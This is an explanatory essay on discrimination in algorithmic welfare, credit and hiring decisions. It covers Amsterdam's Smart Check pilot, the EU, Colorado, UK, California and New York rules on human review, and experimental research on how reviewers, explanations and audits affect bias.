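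In 2023 the city ran a live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this problem, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the people who applied that summer, or those people may have differed from earlier applicants.

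Chance may also have contributed. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap between the sexes at least as wide as the pilot's about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that would happen about one time in thirty.

The pilot is therefore good evidence that a successful test on old applications does not guarantee fairness on new ones, but it does not show that reweighting never works. Amnesty International (2026) lists technical measures among the safeguards it considers ineffective against discrimination in risk profiling. Some project staff wanted another year to improve the model, but the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000,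 plus €35,000 on consultants.

Smart Check's entry on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register marks the system as out of use. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better selection than staff among the model's advantages, although the pilot had not confirmed this.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own tests had shown that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants, and it had made no systematic attempt to correct these biases. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

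## What the law requires of human review

If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check, human investigators would still have examined the applications it flagged. Under several laws, a person's rights depend on whether a human reviewer takes part in the decision, and some of these laws also specify what the reviewer must know or do.

### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

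There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

The contract exception may be wider than it sounds. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to produce a shortlist. The exception would then allow automation at the stage where most applicants are rejected.

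The word "solely" also leaves an obvious loophole, because a bank could pay someone to click "confirm" on every refusal and then argue that a person had decided. The same guidelines reject this argument. *Better Together* explains that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a "token gesture" is not enough. A clerk who is not allowed to overrule the software clearly fails this test. The test is harder to apply to an officer who is allowed to overrule it but never does, because the bank can reply that all 500 refusals she confirmed were correct.

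### When a score is itself the decision

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions harder to evade. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. It argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

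The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, even though only SCHUFA knew how the score had been calculated. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, because the decision would have been the bank's.

Article 22 may therefore apply even when a bank employs a loan officer. The Court did not say how closely decisions must follow a score. A bank that refuses 98 of 100 low scorers almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60 might not. The ruling also concerned a score that one company supplied to another. Its reasoning probably extends to a recruiter who interviews only the candidates at the top of a vendor's ranking, but the Court did not have to decide that.

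In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed with an income €200 higher.

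If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. A national law cannot exclude trade secrets from access in every case.

Even an explanation that named the customer's postcode would leave her without the group data she needs to recognise a proxy.

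### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 14 requires developers, whom the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The reviewer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

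| Ability | What it could mean for a loan officer | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the training data included few people under 25 | Single files do not reveal a gap between groups |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Noticing the temptation to accept "decline" on a busy day | Awareness may not change what the officer does |
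| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that 0.75 describes how often similar borrowers repaid | The officer may take an explanation as proof that the system works |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approving someone marked "decline" | The officer may fear blame if the borrower defaults |
| Intervene or stop the system | Halting refusals after a faulty update | The officer may control only her own files |

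Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to override the software, but a system can meet this requirement even if no reviewer ever does. The duty on automation bias is especially modest. In the European experiment, the hiring and banking professionals were warned that their system could lead them to discriminate, but their choices still shifted toward its recommendations.

*Better Together* identifies a problem with how the Act divides oversight between developers and deployers. The developer chooses the technical oversight measures but may know little about the people a particular bank serves. The bank knows them, but its role under the Act is mainly to carry out the developer's measures. Developers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn from deployers that way, but the Act does not require the two to plan oversight together before first use. The article also criticises the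 lack of explicit rules on organisational oversight, which could leave too much of the burden on the individual reviewer, the weakest link.

Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time for each file. The bank must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if a serious risk appears. It must tell people that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

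Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people whom a decision based on a high-risk system affects significantly and adversely. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even when a person made the final choice, so it can help applicants whose cases fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not entitle them to a new decision.

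Most of these duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring, lending and benefits, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Commission said it proposed a delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. *Better Together* reported in 2025 that the International Organization for Standardization was still developing guidelines on human oversight. Until the high-risk rules apply, someone refused a loan in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

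### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The new law removes the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that deployers no longer need risk management programmes or impact assessments. These were the requirements most likely to make an employer compare results between groups. The remaining provisions are mostly notices and rights for individuals, which apply to decisions from 1 January 2027.

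Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review more fully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training for the task, authority to approve, change or override the decision, and enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits, the types of input used, and the main factors behind it. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and "not default to the system output".

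Some of these conditions fit the research on reviewers well. Law students caught most of an assistant's mistakes when they could check its advice against court documents, and the duty to consider primary evidence would require reviewers to consult such documents too. The ban on defaulting is harder to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the software in 50 cases out of 50 may have read every file carefully or none of them. People who distrust a system's advice can also follow it without realising.

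The larger weakness is that few people may get such a review. Applicants have to request it after an adverse outcome, and the deployer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a model approves 420 of 1,000 applicants in group $a$ and 600 of 1,000 in group $b$, and 10% of the rejected applicants in each group ask for review. If half of those requests succeed, a remarkably high rate for an appeal, another 29 people are approved in group $a$ and 20 in group $b$. The selection-rate ratio rises only from 0.70 to 0.72.

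The right to correct data does little against proxy discrimination either. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date, but the statute does not require anyone to correct a prediction or a score. If a model lowers a woman's score because of a career gap she really had, her record contains no error for her to correct.

The statute also exempts many fraud-prevention technologies. Depending on how regulators read that exemption, it could cover a system like the Dutch childcare model, which chose benefit claims for checking. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. For the first year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

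Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. If they do, the new act divides fault between developer and deployer, and it voids contracts that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Goodwin expects this to encourage both to test their systems even though they no longer have an explicit duty to do so. That is plausible for a vendor who fears a large claim, but only if applicants are able to bring one.

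### Colorado's rules on reviewers and influence

The attorney general had to write more detailed rules before the act takes effect. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required, where feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It barred automated systems from assisting the review and required that the applicant get an answer within 45 days. A deployer that called a review commercially unreasonable would have to prove it. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for severe and irreversible denials of a basic need, such as housing.

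One example in that draft shows how little a meaningful review might involve. A shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. A model that relies on a proxy can work as its developer intended, so a check for malfunction would not detect the proxy. The example is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which makes considering primary evidence part of the definition.

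The US Chamber of Commerce objected to a revised draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on its behalf that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That summary omits the statute's conditions on evidence, information and not defaulting to the output. EPIC and two other consumer groups, by contrast, asked for stronger rules.

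*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The act covers only systems that materially influence a decision. The state presumes this influence if a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree.

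Crenshaw had complained that the October version, in which it also mattered whether the output matched the outcome, confused correlation with causation. The objection is sound, but the employer, unlike a rejected applicant, can keep records of how its recruiters decide, so it seems fair to make the employer produce them.

### The UK and California

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnic origin. They must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention if asked. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement". According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), rubber-stamping would probably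 not count as meaningful under the data protection regulator's draft guidance.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules do not cover a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. Companies below certain thresholds for revenue and data are exempt.

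Where California's rules apply, a business must let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or appeal it to a person afterwards. An employer is exempt if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Unlike a right to individual review, this exception gives employers a reason to test for differences between groups.

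The same loan officer can therefore have quite different legal effects.

| Law | Can a genuine reviewer take the decision outside the rule? | What can the applicant get? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless the decision draws strongly on a score | Human intervention, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| AI Act | No | An explanation, but no right to a second decision |
| Colorado | Only if the output did not materially influence the decision | Review on request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |
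| UK | Yes | Human intervention on request |
| California | Yes | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

### Whether these laws make matters worse

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases, and he argues from the research that people cannot do this reliably. Yet the promise of a human reviewer makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the reviewer. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on that person instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

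Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. Under such a rule, Amsterdam's failed pilot would count as a case where the checks worked.

The evidence on reviewers is too mixed to fully support the argument. Danish recruiters and Pennsylvania child-welfare workers both narrowed gaps that their software would have produced. The studies do support the view that nobody can assume a reviewer will help without testing it, which is enough to justify Green's proposal. Colorado partly fits his worry, because legislators kept human review while repealing the duty to prevent discrimination. But Goodwin attributes the repeal to concern about overregulation, so the promise of review may have had little to do with it.

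One reply is that human review serves purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together* argues that software cannot be liable for harm, so a person or organisation has to answer for it. This argument supports holding the deployer responsible more than it supports having an employee review the software's decisions. A bank is a legal person, so a court can order it to pay whether or not a loan officer confirmed the refusal.

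The argument from dignity is stronger. A model scores people based on how others with similar records behaved, whereas a human reviewer can listen to what is different about this case. *Better Together* gives the example of a teacher who learns that a student's poor marks come from caring for siblings at home. People may reasonably want such a hearing even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. But its value depends on the hearing being real. A form letter that falsely claims someone considered the applicant's circumstances is arguably more disrespectful than an openly automated refusal.

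Review can also let applicants contest a decision, provided they know what to contest. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on Colorado's rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. A good explanation may be enough for an applicant to contest a wrong employment date, but to contest a proxy, the applicant most needs to know how the rule affects other people.

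These replies are compatible with Green's proposal, because the law could require an agency both to prove that its system works and to give each applicant a hearing. But a hearing still does not protect against indirect discrimination. A reviewer who listens sympathetically to one woman's reasons for her career gap may reverse her rejection, but the rule will continue to reject other women with career gaps who do not ask for a review.

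## Designing human review, monitoring and appeals

An employer needs someone to correct individual decisions and someone to find and change rules that disadvantage a group. Either person can fail if, for example, they lack the necessary permissions, have too little time or earn a bonus for working quickly.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. Causal power means they can change the result. Epistemic access means they know enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Self-control means they can pay attention and carry out what they decide, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent. Fitting intentions means they want to do the job properly.

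These conditions come from philosophical argument and cited research, not a new experiment, and they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. They still help identify why a review fails. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an employer can't fairly blame a recruiter who lacked one of them. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone scenario in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash.

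### Roles in a hiring system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of three people overseeing software that scores recorded job interviews. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0 to 100. The transcription makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, especially for people whose first language is not English, and those mistakes can lower the rating.

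| Person | What they watch | What they have to work with | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Each applicant's sound quality, accent and transcript | A tool that warns of transcription errors | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Ratings for different groups over time | A dashboard of accuracy and fairness measures | Warn the others or stop the software |
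| Compliance officer | Whether a reported problem is a fairness problem | Reports from the other two | Warn the others, stop the software or propose a fix |

The hiring manager has the hardest position because the same person must fill the job quickly and watch for unfairness, which Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. If the only way to correct a bias is to invite someone who looks less suitable, the manager has a reason to overlook it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that making work more motivating can encourage better intentions. However, more motivating work would not remove a target that rewards speed.

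The example also lets two people stop the software but requires neither to do so. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two overseers. All three people decide for themselves when to intervene. An employer could fix this by setting a limit in advance and naming one person who must order a pause when the results cross it.

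### Single cases and group results

Judging an application and monitoring the whole process require different evidence, so it makes sense to give them to different people.

| | Judging one case | Watching group results |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the evidence support this decision? | Does the process disadvantage a group? |
| Who | A trained recruiter | An analyst who does not have vacancies to fill |
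| Data | The application, the job requirements and the software's output | Every decision, including automatic rejections, with group data |
| Reason to act | The output conflicts with the evidence | A gap crosses a limit set in advance |
| Power | Change this result | Investigate, and have the compliance officer pause the software |

The recruiter does not need to know an applicant's ethnicity, while the analyst can do little without it.

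Setting the limit is difficult because some gaps are unavoidable. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of ten women and ten men who apply for a job. The employer invites three women and four men, so the ratio of their invitation rates is 0.75, which would fail the four-fifths rule. But seven invitations can't be divided evenly between two groups, so this is the smallest gap possible. The article also notes that the AI Act leaves unclear whether the deployer's overseer must accept the developer's definition of fairness.

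Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an analyst tests for a gap between groups every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, an even-handed process has a 46% chance of triggering at least one in a year. Lowering the monthly risk to 0.4% cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but the analyst will then take longer to notice a real gap. A sensible compromise is to investigate when a result crosses the 5% threshold and pause the system when it crosses the 0.4% threshold. Reviewers should act on some faults without waiting for a statistical test, such as an update that rejects everyone with a foreign qualification.

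While the system is paused, people make the decisions, and the analyst should keep measuring for bias because they may have biases of their own, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did.

### Changing how recruiters review a case

One proposal is to have recruiters make their own judgement before seeing the software's advice. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high risk score can act as an anchor, drawing attention to information that fits it. They cite research in which making people think for a while before deciding partly countered this effect, though people liked the system less. Judging first does not address prejudice that the recruiter already holds.

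Recording reviewers' decisions both before and after they see the software's advice can help detect selective adherence. Suppose a recruiter wants to invite 40 people from each of two groups, and the software then advises rejecting all 80. If the recruiter switches to rejection for 30 people in one group and 12 in the other, that is good evidence of selective adherence. A log of only the final decisions would not show these changes.

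Giving recruiters more time might reduce bias, but it is expensive. Ten minutes for each of 2,000 applications comes to 333 hours. None of the hiring experiments described earlier varied the time allowed, so they can't show how much bias the extra hours would prevent. An employer could instead give recruiters fewer cases to review. Sterz and colleagues mention tools that set aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair. These tools could miss indirect discrimination, though, because an unfair evaluation can look ordinary.

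*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a program that could help people choose which cases to review. Each time the system scores an applicant, the program generates similar applicants and checks whether the system treats them very differently. If a one-year career gap halves an otherwise identical applicant's score, the program would warn the recruiter immediately. Someone still has to decide which applicants count as similar, and if that person treats a career gap as a relevant difference, the program will not issue a warning.

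Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the software. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may then avoid overrides they would find hard to explain. Asking for a reason for agreement too would remove this incentive to agree, but it would add paperwork and probably produce a lot of copied text. This argument is based on how people respond to accountability, and it needs to be tested directly.

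Seeded test cases, which contain an error the employer already knows about, have somewhat better support. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors in training became better at spotting them later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training on known-wrong cases, and adds that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure how many files people process. Employers could also mix such cases into normal work to check whether recruiters stay alert, provided nobody sends the results to real applicants.

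A few test cases with planted errors can't precisely measure how well one recruiter catches errors. A recruiter who catches 12 out of 20 might have a long-run rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%. The cases also have to include errors that involve proxies. A recruiter who notices a missing qualification may still follow a proxy such as a career gap, so the employer should also give different recruiters matched copies of an application, with and without the gap.

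### What explanations do to overrides

Designers often have software highlight the features behind its advice, hoping that people will notice when the advice is wrong. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this by asking participants whether short biographies described professors or teachers. Two AI models gave the same recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. One group of participants saw a model that highlighted gendered words, a second saw a model that highlighted words relevant to the job, and a third saw no explanation.

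Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI's advice when the explanation highlighted gender, but those overrides were no more accurate. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more of the stereotypical advice, for example by labelling more women as professors, whether or not the advice was correct. This reduced the difference in error rates between men and women, while highlighting job-related words increased it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups of participants.

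For example, suppose the software labels 50 women as teachers, and ten of them are really professors. A suspicious reviewer who changes ten of the 50 labels at random will, on average, correct two errors and create eight new ones. More women are now labelled as professors, but the reviewer has not learned to recognise which labels were wrong.

Explanations are even less useful when a model discriminates through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The researchers used real loan records, added an invented gender or college, and trained the models to mark down women or graduates of women's colleges. Each participant judged ten applicants, learned that the model was biased, and judged ten more. Some also learned which colleges had mostly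 female students. The table covers the model that used colleges.

| Comparison | Did people see the model as less fair? | Effect on women's approval rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none | No significant change | Fell |
| After learning of the bias and the college link, without explanations | Yes | No significant change |
| After learning of both, with explanations | Yes | Rose |
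| Explanations and both disclosures against none of them | Yes | No significant change |

Explanations alone made decisions less fair, and the disclosures roughly offset this effect, so women fared no better with both than with neither. When the model used gender directly, explanations helped people notice the unfairness, but their decisions still became less fair.

The participants' written reasons help explain this. Some who saw a women's college marked as a negative feature adopted the model's bias as their own reason, writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Requiring reviewers to give reasons could therefore make a biased decision look better justified. The reasons could still help an analyst who reads hundreds of them notice that the same colleges recur.

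The participants were not lenders, and the bias was stronger and simpler than most employers would encounter. Goyal and colleagues also point out that it would be better to fix a known bias in the model itself. Telling reviewers about the proxy makes most sense when the deployer rents a model it cannot change.

Another option is to show reviewers similar past cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports experiments in which such examples helped people use good advice without following more bad advice. Lists of important features made them rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong. But past cases would be a poor guide if prejudiced recruiters had decided them.

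### Showing people a chart of the model's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how strongly a model supposedly favoured one ethnic group and which features contributed. The 48 non-expert participants, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates based on real court records. The researchers balanced the records so that reoffending was equally common in every group.

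Everyone made decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the chart. For each person, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction, and then averaged these gaps.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average accuracy gap by race | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
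| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| AI advice and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but the gaps may have narrowed because participants made more decisions in some conditions than in others. The last column shows the gaps expected by chance for someone who is right 60% of the time for both races, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy. With eight decisions, four for each race, one extra mistake changes the accuracy for that race by 25 points, compared with about six points with 32 decisions. The average gap would therefore shrink across the three conditions even if nobody's behaviour changed. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of decisions did not matter, but the reported gaps closely follow the pattern expected by chance.

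Some results don't depend on that measure. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the candidates people denied parole, the average share who had reoffended rose from 45.3% when they worked alone to 62.8% with the chart, though the first figure is based on very few denials per person. The chart also made the software harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

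Even if the benefit is real, employers might not see it in practice. The advice was simulated and was right exactly half the time, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. The charts showed bias generated from random numbers. A fairer test would use a real model with measured bias, the same number of decisions in each condition, and people who do the job for a living.

### Discretion in German consumer lending

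Experiments usually put one person in front of one recommendation, but decisions at banks are more complicated. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studied German consumer lending through a discussion with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. In the process it describes, software rates each application green, yellow or red. Green normally leads to approval and red to refusal. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who can reassess it largely independently.

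Managers shape the result earlier by setting the rules that determine the lights. Front-desk advisers can also shape it by helping applicants enter their details correctly or by asking for a manual decision. One interviewee described parents on parental leave who got a mortgage because a colleague agreed to process the application by hand. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the institute behind the study, adds that front-desk staff have no authority over clear cases and decide only exceptional ones.

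This arrangement protects people with borderline scores, but not necessarily those with low scores. Suppose scores from 40 to 60 get a yellow light, and a postcode penalty lowers someone's score from 45 to 35. The applicant now gets a red light and loses the normal route to an analyst. An online applicant may also have no adviser to ask for an exception. A bank could reduce this risk by sending analysts a random sample of red cases.

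Incentives affect how staff use any discretion they have. Züger and colleagues expect staff to be more cautious if their bonus or promotion depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much they lend. Staff who fear punishment for a bad loan may also be less willing to go against the software. Experience can make decisions worse as well as better. One adviser described a credit department that turned down a business customer because of an earlier default in the same industry.

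Many staff did not understand the system well enough to judge its limits. Some called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. The interviews show how discretion works, but they do not measure whether it narrows or widens gaps between groups.

### New York's bias audits

Outside checks could reveal problems that an employer's own staff miss or prefer not to find. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It does not cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

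The law also applies to fewer systems than its aim suggests. The city's rules limit it to software whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters have enough influence to exempt the software.

For Null Compliance, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, didn't use the software it covers, or decided that it didn't apply to them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

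Applicants and regulators can spot a large gap from a published ratio. But the auditor may combine data from several employers, so a vendor's average can look acceptable even when the result at one employer is poor. The ratio also doesn't show which proxy is behind a gap or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down the likely harms of a system before using it. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. This duty does not cover most private employers, though the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing.

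Such an assessment can expose a missing role or a badly chosen target while changes are still easy to make. It can't establish how the system will behave in use; even Amsterdam's tests on past applications failed to predict that. An assessment is more useful if it sets a measurable limit and specifies who will check it and on what date.

### Who an appeal misses

In a study of 267 people, *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* reports that being able to contest a loan decision made the process seem fairer, but finds no evidence that human oversight did. The study measured perceived fairness, not whether appeals corrected mistakes.

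People can appeal a decision only if they know it was made. A woman whom the Danish job portal's software leaves off its list of candidates receives no rejection, and neither does someone who is never shown the vacancy by advertising software. Even people who apply may hear nothing, or may assume that a stronger candidate got the job.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of those rejected, because appealing takes time, confidence and some idea of what went wrong. If 5% of rejected women and 5% of rejected men appeal and succeed equally often, the employer still can't tell from this whether the software rejected too many women. The employer learns more from appeals when it looks for a shared cause and then searches for other people it affected.

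### One hiring system from purchase to appeal

Suppose an employer expects 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants each quarter and buys software that scores recorded interviews. The employer could combine the safeguards as follows.

| Step | Who acts | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buyer and technician | A poor target, missing records or a vendor that refuses testing | How the software will treat this employer's applicants |
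| Silent trial | Analyst | Transcription errors and large gaps, before they affect anyone | Problems in small groups or after later updates |
| Case review | Recruiters | Good candidates with low scores | Bias that recruiters share with the software |
| Group monitoring | Analyst and compliance officer | A gap across many decisions | Gaps for traits that nobody records, and whether a gap is justified |
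| Outside audit | Independent auditor | Calculation errors and results that managers ignored | Anything missing from the records |
| Appeal | A recruiter new to the case | Wrong facts and special circumstances | People who do not know that they can appeal |

Before signing, the employer insists on access to every score, notice of each update, and the right to switch the software off without a penalty. It then runs the software for one quarter without using the scores in any decision. If the transcripts are much less accurate for some accents, the employer can still reject the product or demand a fix.

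Once the software is in use, recruiters judge the candidates it recommends before they see the scores. Each quarter, they also review 200 rejected women and 200 rejected men, chosen at random and mixed with other files, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. If they would have invited 20 of the women and eight of the men, the software is probably missing more good female candidates than male ones, since a gap this wide would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. With half as many reviews, the same difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

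The analyst meanwhile finds that the software recommended 300 men and 220 women, a ratio of 0.73. A gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times. The result crosses the limit the employer set at the start, so the compliance officer must pause the software, even if managers want to fill the jobs quickly. The technician then finds that the gap is widest among people who mention a career break. The software can return only after a new test and approval from someone other than the technician who fixed it.

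The employer tells every rejected applicant that software scored the interview, what lowered the score and how to appeal. Suppose 30 women appeal, 12 succeed, and nine of those 12 had mentioned a career break. The employer then searches all 1,480 rejections for mentions of a career break and reviews those applications again, including the men's. Some of the jobs will already be filled, so the employer should hold a few interview places open until the appeal period ends. The search can't identify people who decided not to apply because the job required a recorded interview.
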